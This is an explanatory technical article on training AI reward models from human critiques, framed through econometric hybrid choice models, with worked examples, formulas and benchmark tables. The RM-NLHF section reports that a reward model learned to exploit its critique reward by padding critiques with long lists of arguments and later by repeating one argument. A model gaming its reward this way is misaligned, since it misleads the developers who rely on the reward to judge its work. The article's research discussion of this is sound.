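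Baburajan and colleagues also fitted a combined model in which ratings and text feed into the same latent attitudes. The model uses either ratings or text from each person, never both, so the data can't show that the two measure the same thing. The researchers then used the model to translate text into ratings. For the statement "I will find autonomous vehicles easy to use", the translation produced 31 percent "strongly disagree" and 5 percent "agree". Among people who rated the statement themselves, the figures were 4 and 39 percent. Many different sets of ratings add up to the same attitude score, so a formula that computes attitudes from ratings is unreliable for inferring ratings from attitudes. A measurement equation instead predicts the answers from the attitude, and the analyst can check those predictions directly.

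### Adjectives as indicators

Glerum, Atasoy and Bierlaire (2013), in *Using semi-open questions to integrate perceptions in choice models*, used text as an indicator. The CarPostal survey, which supplied the nine attitude statements in the earlier example, also asked people to describe each means of transport with three adjectives. The researchers kept the comfort-related adjectives for trains, city transport and post buses, at most nine per person. Twenty-five students and university employees rated each adjective from −2 (uncomfortable) to 2 (comfortable). These ratings were the indicators in a joint model of 2,265 journeys, whose measurement equation was $m = Dz + \eta$ plus a constant.

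The latent variable $z$ is how comfortable a person finds public transport, and it affects how much they mind the travel time. When the model uses the most typical evaluator's ratings, a person one standard deviation more comfortable would pay about 1 franc less to save an hour on public transport, from an average of around 12. The effect is statistically clear but small, and a plain logit with the same background facts fits the choices slightly better than this model.

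One evaluator gave +2 to both "comfortable" and "uncomfortable", and +1 to "suffocating", apparently rating how relevant each word was to comfort instead of whether it was good or bad. The model built on these ratings predicts nearly the same market shares as the others. The constants in the utility equations keep the predicted shares close to the observed ones almost regardless of what the text contributes, so this similarity is weak evidence for the robustness that Glerum and colleagues infer from it. Predictions for individual travelers varied more between evaluators. A developer checking a language model's coding of critiques should therefore compare individual codes with human ones, because average predictions can be accurate even when the coding has serious errors.

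### Perceptions and attitudes

Critiques mostly report perceptions of a particular option rather than attitudes that a person carries from one choice to the next. For a traveler, how comfortable a particular bus seems is a perception, while an aversion to rushing is an attitude. The critique "The date is wrong" likewise describes one answer and reveals little about the annotator's general outlook.

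The structural equation for a perception needs facts about the thing perceived. Glerum and colleagues used only facts about the traveler: language region, age, employment and number of cars. To simulate an increase in comfort, they had to remove one car from each household, without changing anything about the buses. This raised the predicted share of public transport from 27.8 to 28.3 percent. A reward model built this way would be useless, because it has to distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones before any annotator has seen them.

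Attitudes still matter, as the weights that annotators give to their perceptions. Let $z_{\text{acc}}$ be how much more accurate answer 1 seems than answer 2, and $z_{\text{warm}}$ how much warmer. For annotator $n$, the utility difference between the answers is

$$u_n = \Gamma_{n,\text{acc}}\, z_{n,\text{acc}} + \Gamma_{n,\text{warm}}\, z_{n,\text{warm}} + \varepsilon_n.$$

$z_{\text{acc}}$ is close to zero for an annotator who overlooks the wrong date, and $\Gamma_{\text{acc}}$ is close to zero for one who doesn't mind it. Only the product of the two can be inferred from choices, but a critique that mentions the date is evidence about $z_{\text{acc}}$ itself.

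Research gives some support for treating stated reasons as tied to the options. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, asked people to explain their choices between monetary lotteries and had a language model identify the reasons. These varied mainly with the lotteries on offer and less from person to person. They also pointed to the chosen option in 95 percent of trials. This shows that a language model can code such text, but reasons invented to fit the choice would agree with it just as well. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* offers a more independent test. Its five studies compared people's accounts of how they had weighed the options with what the researchers inferred from their choices. The accuracy of these accounts varied a lot between individuals but was often high.

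### What silence can mean

*Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes open questions as a good way to find out what is at the top of people's minds, because no list of options steers their attention. However, as with critiques, a consideration that people don't mention may still have affected their choice.

In the tax example, 35 percent of annotators mention the error, and 55 percent pick the accurate answer. If nobody mentions an error without noticing it, the share who noticed could be as low as 35 percent, which would mean that everyone who noticed it mentioned it. The share could be as high as 69 percent, which would mean that nobody who overlooked the error picked the accurate answer. The true figure is 50 percent, but every value in the range fits the data perfectly.

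The reason is again a shortage of equations. There are two possible choices, each with or without a mention of the error, which makes four combinations. Their shares add up to one, so the data give only three independent numbers. The model has four unknowns: the share who notice the error, their chance of mentioning it, and the chance of picking the accurate answer in each of the two groups. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) applies the same kind of count to texts coded for whether they mention each of five ways of using digital content. The five yes-or-no codes give 31 independent numbers, enough for five latent groups with 29 parameters but too few for six groups with 35.

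Coding more attributes can therefore help. If the analyst also records whether each critique mentions warmth, the data give seven numbers for six unknowns. But the extra equations are valid only if, within each group, mentioning warmth is unrelated to mentioning the error. That is doubtful when annotators write only one or two sentences, as they did for HelpSteer3, because an annotator who writes about tone has less room to mention the date.

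### A measurement equation for a coded critique

Suppose a person or a language model codes each critique as favoring answer 1, favoring answer 2 or silent, once for accuracy and once for warmth. The simplest measurement equation is an ordered probit with silence as the middle category, like "neutral" on an agreement scale. It reads silence as near-indifference. To allow for annotators who have an opinion and leave it out, let $\rho_a$ be the chance that someone with something to say about attribute $a$ writes it down. Then

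$$\begin{aligned}
P(m_a = \text{favors 1} \mid z_a) &= \rho_a\, \Phi(D_a z_a - \tau_a) \\
P(m_a = \text{favors 2} \mid z_a) &= \rho_a\, \Phi(-D_a z_a - \tau_a),
\end{aligned}$$

and the remaining probability goes to silence. The threshold $\tau_a$ is how large a difference must seem before it is worth mentioning, and $D_a$ is the loading. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. Setting $\rho_a = 1$ gives back the ordered probit.

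With a loading and a threshold of 1, the equation gives these probabilities for accuracy:

| Perceived accuracy gap $z_{\text{acc}}$ | Chance of writing it down, $\rho_{\text{acc}}$ | Favors 1 | Silent | Favors 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 42% | 58% | 0% |

Suppose the true value of $\rho_{\text{acc}}$ is 0.5, but the analyst treats silence as indifference and fits the ordered probit to the last two rows. The best fit has a threshold of about 1.4 and a loading of about 0.6 instead of 1. The critiques seem to depend only weakly on accuracy because half of the annotators who had a view on it didn't mention it.

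The low loading does little harm if the analyst only wants to estimate $z$, because it correctly makes silence weak evidence of indifference. But it can mislead an analyst who compares attributes. Suppose annotators care equally about accuracy and warmth but always write down what they think about warmth. The loadings are then 0.6 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that accuracy matters less to them. The reference-indicator rule makes accuracy seem to matter more, because it sets both loadings to 1 by making the unit of perceived accuracy about 1.65 times as large. The weight $\Gamma_{\text{acc}}$ is then about 1.65 times as large as $\Gamma_{\text{warm}}$. Fixing the variance of each perception, as Bhat and Dubey do, avoids this second error.

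A constant $\rho$ is also the least harmful case. If annotators leave out what seems too obvious to mention, $\rho$ falls as the gap grows. If $\rho$ is 0.5 for a gap of 1 and 0.2 for a gap of 2, the share of critiques that favor answer 1 on accuracy drops from 25 to 17 percent as the gap grows from 1 to 2, and the loading over that range would be negative. If tax workers notice more errors and are also more willing to write about them, a model with a single $\rho$ attributes the whole difference in how often they mention errors to noticing.

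Silence that depends on the choice is worse, because it breaks conditional independence. In the earlier example, 80 percent of the annotators who notice the wrong date pick the accurate answer. Suppose that 85 percent of those who pick the accurate answer mention the error, but only 10 percent of those who pick the warm one do. Overall, 70 percent still mention it, but 97 percent of the critiques that mention an error now come from people who picked the accurate answer. A model that assumes conditional independence would therefore estimate that 97 percent of those who notice the error reject the warm answer. The developer would decide that hardly anyone knowingly accepts a wrong date and would spend the money on fact-checking tools, although one in five of those who noticed the error accepted it.

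### Wording, effort and follow-up questions

Annotators also differ in how much they write and how clearly. In an example from Haaland and colleagues, one person explaining an economic forecast may describe every step of their reasoning, while another writes only that they used their knowledge of economics. A critique that says only "more helpful overall" is similarly vague. The phrase could refer to accuracy, warmth or neither, and coding both as unmentioned makes the annotator look indifferent to them.

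An attitude survey reduces such errors by including several questions about the same latent variable, but an annotator usually writes only one critique per comparison. An annotator who judges hundreds of pairs writes hundreds of critiques, but these mainly reveal the annotator's writing habits and weights, $\rho$ and $\Gamma$. To learn how accurate a particular answer seems to people, the developer needs critiques of that answer from several annotators.

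When a critique doesn't mention an error, a cheaper way to find out whether the annotator saw it is to ask. After the choice and the critique, the developer could ask a random sample of the silent annotators whether they had seen a factual error in either answer. In the original tax example, 23 percent of the silent annotators, or 15 percent of all annotators, would truthfully say yes. Adding the 35 percent who mentioned the error unprompted gives the correct total of 50 percent. The question should come last so that it can't affect the choice or the critique. A closed question draws attention to its subject, and an annotator who gets it first may go back and check the date. Even asking for the critique before the choice can make people deliberate more, as Haaland and colleagues note, and the text would then be partly a mediator. Even when the closed question comes last, some annotators may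 claim to have seen an error that they missed.

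## How reward models are trained on critiques

Developers who have critiques can train a network to predict both the critiques and the preference, or train a reward model to write its own critiques. Reward models such as Critique-out-Loud and GenRM have written critiques before judging since at least 2024. Designs from 2026 differ mainly in whether they reward only the verdict or the critique as well.

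### Predicting the critique alongside the score

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, train a model to judge edited images. The network reads the original image, the edited image and the instruction, and condenses them into a list of numbers, $h$. One output layer turns $h$ into scores for how well the edit follows the instruction and how good it looks. Another uses $h$ to predict a critique, word by word. Training minimizes

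$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}},$$

where $L_{\text{rank}}$ is small when the preferred edit is likely to score higher, and $L_{\text{text}}$ is small when the words of the critique are probable. The main version sets $\alpha$ to 0.7. After training, the developer can drop the text layer, so scoring is as fast as with an ordinary reward model.

This is the closest of the current designs to a hybrid choice model, since the score and the text both depend on $h$, much as choices and survey answers both depend on $z$. But $h$ has no random term like $\nu$, so it cannot represent two people who see the same edit differently. The developer also sets the weighting by picking $\alpha$, and a value of 0.7 gives the text term 2.3 times the weight of the ranking term. A joint log-likelihood instead adds the choice and text terms with equal weight, and the estimated noise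 determines how much each influences the result.

The critiques do not come from the annotators either. GPT-5 wrote all 200,000 of them, after seeing the score already assigned to each edit and with instructions to justify it. To find out what the text contributes, Yang and colleagues trained the same network on other kinds of text. The table gives accuracy in percent on two benchmarks of image judgments:

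| Text the network learns to predict | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Neutral captions that describe the edit | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques shuffled between examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written to justify the score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Neutral captions produce about half of the improvement on each benchmark, although they contain no evaluation. That half seems to come from learning to describe images. Critiques written without the score do nearly as well as those written with it, so GPT-5 was not just restating the scores in words. Whether the gains come from the critiques themselves or from the knowledge of the stronger model that wrote them is a separate question. Shuffling the critiques unsurprisingly does harm, because many of them then praise bad edits.

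The best weight depends on the benchmark. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers accuracy on EditReward-Bench from 85.1 to 84.7 percent but raises it on MMRB2 from 69.3 to 70.9 percent. The critiques also helped when the reward model was used to train an image editor. The editor's score on GEdit-Bench rose from 6.42 to 7.42, compared with 7.24 when the reward model had learned only from rankings.

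### Rewarding only the verdict

The usual way to train a generative reward model needs no human critiques:

1. The model reads a prompt and two answers, and makes several attempts at a critique followed by a verdict.
2. Each attempt earns 1 if its verdict matches the annotators' preference and 0 if it does not.
3. The software subtracts the average reward of the group from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
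4. Training makes every word of the above-average attempts more probable and every word of the below-average ones less probable.

This method is called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Suppose the annotators preferred the accurate answer about the tax deadline, and five of eight attempts agree with them. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct attempt gets a value of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29. An attempt that picks the accurate answer gets +0.77 whether it does so because the other answer has the wrong date or because the accurate answer is shorter.

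Song and colleagues adapt this method to a model that critiques and scores one answer at a time. For each pair in the training data, the model critiques and scores each answer four times. A critique of the preferred answer earns +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the preferred answer's average. For example, if the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 5 and 8 and the rejected answer averages 6, the critique that gave a 5 earns −1 and the other three earn +1. Where annotators called an answer "much better", a score must be on the correct side of the other answer's average by more than one point to earn +1.

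When Song and colleagues used the average Bradley–Terry probability across all pairs of sampled scores as the reward, training collapsed. The model could always raise that probability by pushing the scores further apart, even when their order was already right, so the scores drifted to extremes. The cruder reward avoids this because it stops increasing once the order is right.

Writing a critique improves a reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks of subtle or difficult comparisons. Without the critique, the accuracy of a model with eight billion parameters falls from 77.9 to 76.8 percent on RM-Bench and from 70.0 to 66.4 percent on JudgeBench. With 32 billion parameters and the same training data, the method averages 77.1 percent on the two benchmarks, compared with 71.6 percent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Neither result shows that the critiques give the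 right reasons, because writing any relevant text gives a language model more computation before it produces a score.

Song and colleagues also used GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet to check 1,000 of the critiques. On average, the two models rated 95.9 percent factually correct, 90.3 percent adequate in coverage and 86.0 percent relevant to the score. Generative reward models look worse when their critiques are compared with human ones.

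### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

Wang and colleagues' finding that 20 to 30 percent of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques is a loose summary. On held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, critiques were flawed for 26.1 percent of correct verdicts from gemini-2.5-pro, 33.6 percent from claude-3.7-sonnet and 44.2 percent from RM-R1-7B, a small generative reward model trained on verdicts. Gemini's verdicts matched the annotators' on about 82 percent of HelpSteer3 pairs, so correct verdicts with flawed critiques made up roughly 21 percent of all its judgments.

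Such cases are common because a verdict has only two possible values. If a model finds the decisive difference in 60 percent of pairs and guesses in the rest, it will be right 80 percent of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. In mathematics, where a guess is rarely right, Wang and colleagues found that correct answers almost never came from invalid reasoning.

The exact percentages depend on what counts as flawed. Gemini-2.5-pro served as the judge, including of its own critiques. It listed the decisive arguments in the human critique and in the model's critique, and counted how many matched. The similarity score is

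$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matching arguments}}{\text{arguments in the human critique} + \text{arguments in the model's critique}},$$

and a critique is flawed if this is 0.5 or less. If the human critique reports a fatal error, that error is the only human argument that counts. So if the annotator wrote that the date was wrong, and the model pointed this out along with two other decisive arguments, the score would be $2/(1+3) = 0.5$. The critique would count as flawed even if all three arguments were sound.

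Wang and colleagues checked the judging method on only 49 examples they had labeled by hand. Gemini agreed with their labels on 45, or 92 percent, but with so few examples the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 97 percent. If Gemini misjudges 8 percent of sound critiques and 8 percent of flawed ones, the problem would still be large, with corrected shares of about 22, 30 and 43 percent for the three models.

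On the same 49 examples, language models were often wrong when asked directly whether a critique was correct, without a human critique for comparison. Gemini was right on 73 percent, gpt-5-mini on 49 percent and gpt-4o-mini on 27 percent. GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet gave their favorable ratings in response to this kind of direct question. They may be better at it than the three models tested, but high ratings are weak evidence when nobody has checked the judge against human labels.

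### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

If a correct verdict is poor evidence of a sound critique, the obvious remedy is to reward the critique too. Wang and colleagues proposed such a method, RM-NLHF, in January 2026. Each attempt earns

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda q & \text{if the verdict is correct,} \end{cases}$$

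where $q$ is 1 if the critique's similarity to the human one exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the weight of the critique. With $\lambda = 0.5$, picking the accurate tax answer because the other has the wrong date earns 1.5, and picking it for being short earns 1. To save money, gpt-5-mini does the comparing during training. It agreed with the hand labels on 42 of the 49 examples, or 86 percent.

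Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs have human critiques. For the others, a second network, MetaRM, predicts the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the reward model's critique. MetaRM learns from the pairs with human critiques by minimizing its squared prediction error. It keeps training alongside the reward model, because the critiques change as the reward model learns. When Wang and colleagues trained MetaRM only once at the start, its accuracy declined steadily.

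They also tried training without MetaRM, rewarding critiques on half of the HelpSteer3 pairs and verdicts alone on the other half. This did worse than rewarding verdicts alone on all pairs, which they attribute to conflicting signals. A correct verdict with a weak critique can score below the average attempt on a pair that has a human critique, but above it on a pair that has none.

The reward model learned to exploit the critique reward. When the reward counted only the human arguments a critique covered, the model learned to produce long lists of arguments. When the reward also penalized unmatched arguments, the model eventually learned to repeat the same argument. The final instructions therefore require gpt-5-mini to give a score of zero to any critique that repeats itself.

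The seven-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model averages 63.4 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 percent for the same training without the critique reward. The published average of 64.8 percent omits one of the seven benchmarks, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than the 3.2-point difference between the published averages.

The critiques changed more. With the critique reward, they contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs across the HelpSteer3 validation set, compared with 1,633 without it. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

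Wang and colleagues separately tested whether the critiques helped fix answers, since a critique that resembles a human one may not. They gave gemini-2.5-pro pairs of answers and a critique, and told it to change only what the critique called for. On the programming benchmark HumanEval+, 87.2 percent of the revised answers were correct with critiques from RM-NLHF and 82.3 percent with critiques from the model trained on verdicts alone, a difference of eight problems out of 164. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the figures were 68.4 and 67.0 percent.

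The method did better when its rewards were used to train another model. Four judge models compared that model's answers with those of a model trained using the verdict-only reward model. On average, they rated the RM-NLHF model's answers better in 52 percent of comparisons and worse in 39 percent, with the rest tied.

### From critiques to checklists

EnGRICH, which Li and colleagues introduced in October 2026, breaks each critique into points that software can check one by one, because a single similarity score doesn't show which argument the model missed.

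First, a large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each of the 12,000 human critiques into a short checklist, called a rubric. A smaller network, the rubric writer, then learns to produce such rubrics from the prompt and the two answers alone. Another network, the verifier, learns to label each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique's score is

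$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

For the tax example, the rubric might state that answer 1 gives the right date, answer 2 gives the wrong date, and answer 2 is more reassuring. A critique that covers both dates but omits the tone scores $4/5 = 0.8$. One that covers the tone and the first date but calls the second date correct scores $4/6 = 0.67$. EnGRICH uses $q$ in the same reward formula as RM-NLHF, with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the two critiques would receive rewards of 1.40 and 1.33 if their verdicts were correct. Unlike the similarity score in RM-NLHF, $q$ does not fall when a critique makes points that are not in the rubric.

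The rubric also helps when all eight attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict. They all earn zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The model then gets one chance to revise one of its critiques, seeing the rubric and the labels but not the correct verdict. If the new verdict is correct, the revised attempt replaces the old one, and the model can learn from it.

For the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, Li and colleagues reward the rubric writer when critiques with correct verdicts score higher on its rubrics than critiques with wrong ones. This extends the method without collecting more human critiques, but it brings back part of the original problem. If critiques that praise clear formatting tend to have the correct verdict, the rubric writer will be rewarded for including a point about formatting even when the annotators cared about something else.

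Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with a verdict-only reward and with their own rerun of RM-NLHF, using Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B as starting models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the verdict-only reward in the same experiment. The first column comes from the original RM-NLHF experiment.

| Benchmark | RM-NLHF, original, 7B | RM-NLHF, rerun, 4B | RM-NLHF, rerun, 12B | EnGRICH, 4B | EnGRICH, 12B |
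|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +2.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | +3.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +3.1 | +4.2 |
| SCAN-HPD | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +2.9 | +3.0 |
| HREF | +2.8 | +1.0 | −0.9 | +6.4 | +2.6 |
| LitBench | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| WQ-Arena | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
| WPB | +2.0 | – | – | – | – |
| RM-Bench | – | +0.2 | −0.7 | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| Average | +1.9 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +3.3 | +2.9 |

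The gain from RM-NLHF almost disappears in the rerun. The rerun is not a clean replication, because Li and colleagues were testing a rival method and used different starting models, a third as many human critiques and less training data. Differences of a few tenths of a point also mean little, because the standard error of a single HelpSteer3 accuracy is about 1.2 points. Still, the rerun suggests that rewarding a model for writing critiques that resemble human ones does not reliably improve its verdicts.

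EnGRICH outperforms the verdict-only reward on every benchmark with both starting models. Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. The table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks and the share of correct HelpSteer3 verdicts that came with flawed critiques, both in percent. GPT-5.5 judged the critiques, using the instructions and the 0.5 cutoff from the RM-NLHF experiments.

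| Version | Accuracy, 4B | Flawed, 4B | Accuracy, 12B | Flawed, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2 | 28.1 | 70.3 | 17.1 |
| No reward for critique quality | 66.9 | 34.2 | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| No second try after eight failures | 68.3 | 30.5 | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| Rubric writer trained only on human critiques, then frozen | 66.2 | 33.9 | 66.7 | 23.0 |
| Rubrics used only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.2 | 32.7 | 67.4 | 22.1 |

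The reward for critique quality reduces the share of flawed critiques by 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. Even with the full method, flawed critiques accompany about one in six correct verdicts from the larger model and more than one in four from the smaller.

Freezing the rubric writer after it has learned from the human critiques removes most of the gain. Accuracy is then 66.2 percent for the smaller model and 66.7 percent for the larger, compared with 65.9 and 67.4 percent for the verdict-only reward. Most of the improvement in verdicts therefore depends on continuing to train the rubric writer, largely on pairs without critiques. The human critiques may still be a necessary starting point. Li and colleagues report that accuracy and critique quality both rose as they increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000.

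The version of EnGRICH in the last row of the table rewards critiques on some pairs and only verdicts on the rest. Mixing the two kinds of reward hurt performance in the RM-NLHF experiments, but here it does about as well as the verdict-only reward with the larger model and 1.3 points better with the smaller one.

### Why the reward is not a likelihood

Maximum likelihood fits a hybrid choice model to choices and answers that people have given. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH instead score text that the model has written itself. This changes what the training aims for, starting with the verdict. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer the warm answer, and the model picks it with probability $p$. The expected reward for the verdict is

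$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The likelihood is highest at $p = 0.7$. A model trained on the reward therefore has no incentive to reflect how divided the annotators are.

Adding the critique changes the target again. If the model reaches the correct verdict with probability $\pi$, and its critiques have average quality $\bar q$ when the verdict is correct, the expected reward is $\pi(1 + \lambda \bar q)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a model that is right 90 percent of the time but writes poor critiques ($\bar q = 0.2$) has an expected reward of 0.99, while one that is right only 80 percent of the time but writes good critiques ($\bar q = 0.9$) has 1.16. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, maximizing this reward is not the same as maximizing verdict accuracy.

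The developer also sets $\lambda$ by hand, so it would stay the same if gpt-5-mini became worse at comparing critiques. In a hybrid choice model, by contrast, the analyst estimates each survey question's error variance from the data, so an unreliable question has less influence.

Both methods give a critique no credit when the verdict is wrong. One reason is that in tests by Wang and colleagues, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Another is that a model rewarded for its critiques regardless of the verdict could neglect the verdict. In the RM-NLHF experiments, crediting critiques whether the verdict was right or wrong lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points, though accuracy rose slightly on two of the seven benchmarks.

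But a verdict counts as "wrong" whenever it differs from the annotators' preference. Suppose the annotators preferred the warm tax answer because they overlooked the wrong date, and they described it in their critique as "more complete and helpful". The model then gets no reward for pointing out the wrong date and picking the accurate answer, but gets the full reward if it repeats the annotators' praise and picks the warm one, so the critique reward reinforces their mistake.

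One baseline that Li and colleagues tested does maximize a likelihood, by training the model to reproduce the human critiques and verdicts for the 12,000 pairs word for word. Average accuracy fell from 62.9 to 61.4 percent for the smaller model and rose from 63.1 to 65.2 percent for the larger. The verdict-only reward did better with both models, though it also used the other 48,000 pairs. The baseline probably did poorly because a critique contains dozens of words and a verdict only one, so most of the training goes into imitating the annotators' phrasing. A likelihood for the points a critique makes, like the measurement equation for coded critiques, would avoid this.

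## Whether the extra data improve prediction

Critiques can make a reward model more accurate, although a simple argument implies that they should not in the long run. In 2016, Vij and Walker showed that a hybrid choice model often reduces to an ordinary choice model that predicts choices just as well, so a forecaster with enough choice data would not need attitude answers. The same argument applies to reward models under three conditions, but real reward models often violate them.

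### Taking the latent variable out

A forecaster usually has no attitude ratings for the people whose choices are in question. The hybrid model then has to predict from the observed facts $x$ alone, by averaging the logit over the possible values of the latent variable:

$$P(i \mid x) = \int \frac{e^{B_i x + \Gamma_i z}}{\sum_j e^{B_j x + \Gamma_j z}}\, f(z \mid x)\, dz.$$

$B_i$ and $\Gamma_i$ are the coefficients in the utility of option $i$. The ratings helped to estimate them but do not appear in the formula. Since $z = Ax + \nu$, the analyst can replace $z$ and average over $\nu$ instead:

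$$P(i \mid x) = \int \frac{e^{(B_i + \Gamma_i A)x + \Gamma_i \nu}}{\sum_j e^{(B_j + \Gamma_j A)x + \Gamma_j \nu}}\, f(\nu)\, d\nu.$$

Now write $T_i = B_i + \Gamma_i A$ for the combined coefficient and $\omega_i = \Gamma_i \nu$ for the random part:

$$P(i \mid x) = \int \frac{e^{T_i x + \omega_i}}{\sum_j e^{T_j x + \omega_j}}\, g(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

The latent variable no longer appears in the model, which is now a mixed logit with utility $u = Tx + \omega + \varepsilon$ that an analyst can fit to choices alone. For every hybrid model of this kind, some mixed logit gives the same choice probabilities at every $x$, including values that nobody in the sample had. The best-fitting mixed logit therefore fits the observed choices at least as well as the best-fitting hybrid model.

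The three explanations attribute the tax workers' choices to different causes, but in each of them $T$ is 1 and the unexplained part of utility has a variance of 4. All three therefore predict that 69 percent of tax workers and 50 percent of other annotators pick the correct answer. Learning which explanation is right would not improve the forecast of these percentages.

### Four simulations

Vij and Walker checked the algebra on the artificial bicycle owners they had used to study sample size. They fitted a hybrid model and a mixed logit to 400 datasets of 100 to 1,000 people, then used each fitted model to predict choices in a new dataset. Although the hybrid model had generated the data, which should have favored it, the two models fitted equally well apart from small differences that Vij and Walker attribute to simulation noise.

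Several published studies had nevertheless reported that hybrid models fit choices better. Vij and Walker traced this to baselines that left out observed variables the hybrid models used in their structural equations. They reproduced the effect by dropping age from the mixed logit but not from the hybrid model. With 1,000 people per dataset, the hybrid model fitted much better, both on the data used to estimate it and on new data.

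Some analysts defend such omissions by saying that the variable is not significant in the simpler model. This can happen when its direct and indirect effects cancel. In a dataset Vij and Walker built to show this, age lowers the utility of owning a bicycle by 0.83 per step directly and raises it by 0.83 through the latent variables. But leaving age out of the mixed logit then lowers the log-likelihood only from −66.99 to −67.29. If a variable really is unnecessary in the simpler model, leaving it out can't give the hybrid model a significant advantage.

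A hybrid model can also fit worse than the mixed logit. In another simulation, Vij and Walker fitted a hybrid model that assumed age and gender affect ownership only through concern for the environment. This assumption was false in the simulated population. The ratings fix the relative effects of age and gender on that concern, so the model doesn't allow every value of $T$. It fitted the estimation data slightly but systematically worse than the mixed logit, though the difference nearly vanished on new data.

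Finally, Vij and Walker let the hybrid model use each person's ratings when predicting that person's choice. When neither model had people's ages, the ratings supplied some of the missing information, and the hybrid model did better in 99 of 100 datasets. When both models had the ages, they found no significant gain. Their test seems too strict, because it appears to compare the average gain with the spread of gains across the 100 datasets, and the standard error of that average is only a tenth of the spread. On new data the average gain was about half the spread, or roughly five standard errors. Theory also predicts a small gain, because the ratings contain some information about $\nu$, and $\nu$ affects the choice.

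### Three conditions for reward models

The argument doesn't depend on linear equations or normal distributions. For any joint model of choices and critiques, adding up over all the critiques that an annotator might write gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_m p(y, m \mid x),$$

and comparisons alone are enough to estimate the left-hand side. To conclude that critiques can't improve a reward model's predictions, one has to assume that the score uses only the prompt and the answers, that a model trained on comparisons is flexible enough to represent $p(y \mid x)$, and that comparisons are plentiful.

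The first assumption nearly always holds, since no annotator has critiqued an answer that a language model has just produced. Such a critique would improve prediction if it were available. In the tax example where half of the annotators notice the wrong date, 55 percent pick the accurate answer, so always predicting the accurate answer would be correct 55 percent of the time. A forecaster who read each annotator's critique first, and predicted the accurate answer if it mentioned an error and the warm answer otherwise, would be correct 66 percent of the time.

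Flexibility is usually a safe assumption too. Yang and colleagues drop the text layer of their image-editing reward model after training, which leaves the same network as in their ranking-only baseline. The baseline could therefore have computed any score that the network computes after training on critiques. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models are less flexible in one respect, because they lack the random term $\omega$. Suppose two answers differ by 1 in average reward, and differences in what annotators notice add normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. About 65 percent of annotators then prefer the better answer, compared with 73 percent without the noise. Bradley–Terry can match this only by shrinking the gap between the scores, which may make its predictions worse when either answer is compared with a third. A model with variable noise would fix this without requiring critiques.

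The last assumption is the weakest. HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 comparisons, but prompts and answers can vary without limit, so a reward model has to generalize from sparse examples.

### When comparisons are not enough

When data are limited, the precision of the estimates of $T$ matters. Vij and Walker compared this precision for the two models in two simulated populations. When age could affect bicycle ownership directly as well as through the latent variables, the ratings did not improve precision. The hybrid model's estimates of $T$ were less precise than the mixed logit's with 100 or 200 people and equally precise with 500 or 1,000.

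When age and gender affected ownership only through concern for the environment, and the hybrid model correctly assumed this, its estimates had 30 to 62 percent less variance, roughly the reduction expected from a sample 1.4 to 2.6 times as large. The effects of age and gender on concern could be estimated from the ratings, so the choices were needed only to estimate the effect of concern on ownership. Extra measurements therefore reduce the amount of choice data needed if the model links them to the choices and that link is correct. Yang and colleagues' network links the two more loosely, through shared features.

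Critiques may also help with answers unlike the training data. Suppose the accurate answer is also the longer one in nearly every training pair. A score for accuracy and a score for length then fit the comparisons about equally well, but they would rate a short answer with the right date differently. Numerical ratings of accuracy would barely help distinguish the two scores, since the ratings would also rise with length. The critique "the date is wrong" could help more, because a pretrained language model already connects those words with dates. Econometric models start without any such information about what an indicator means.

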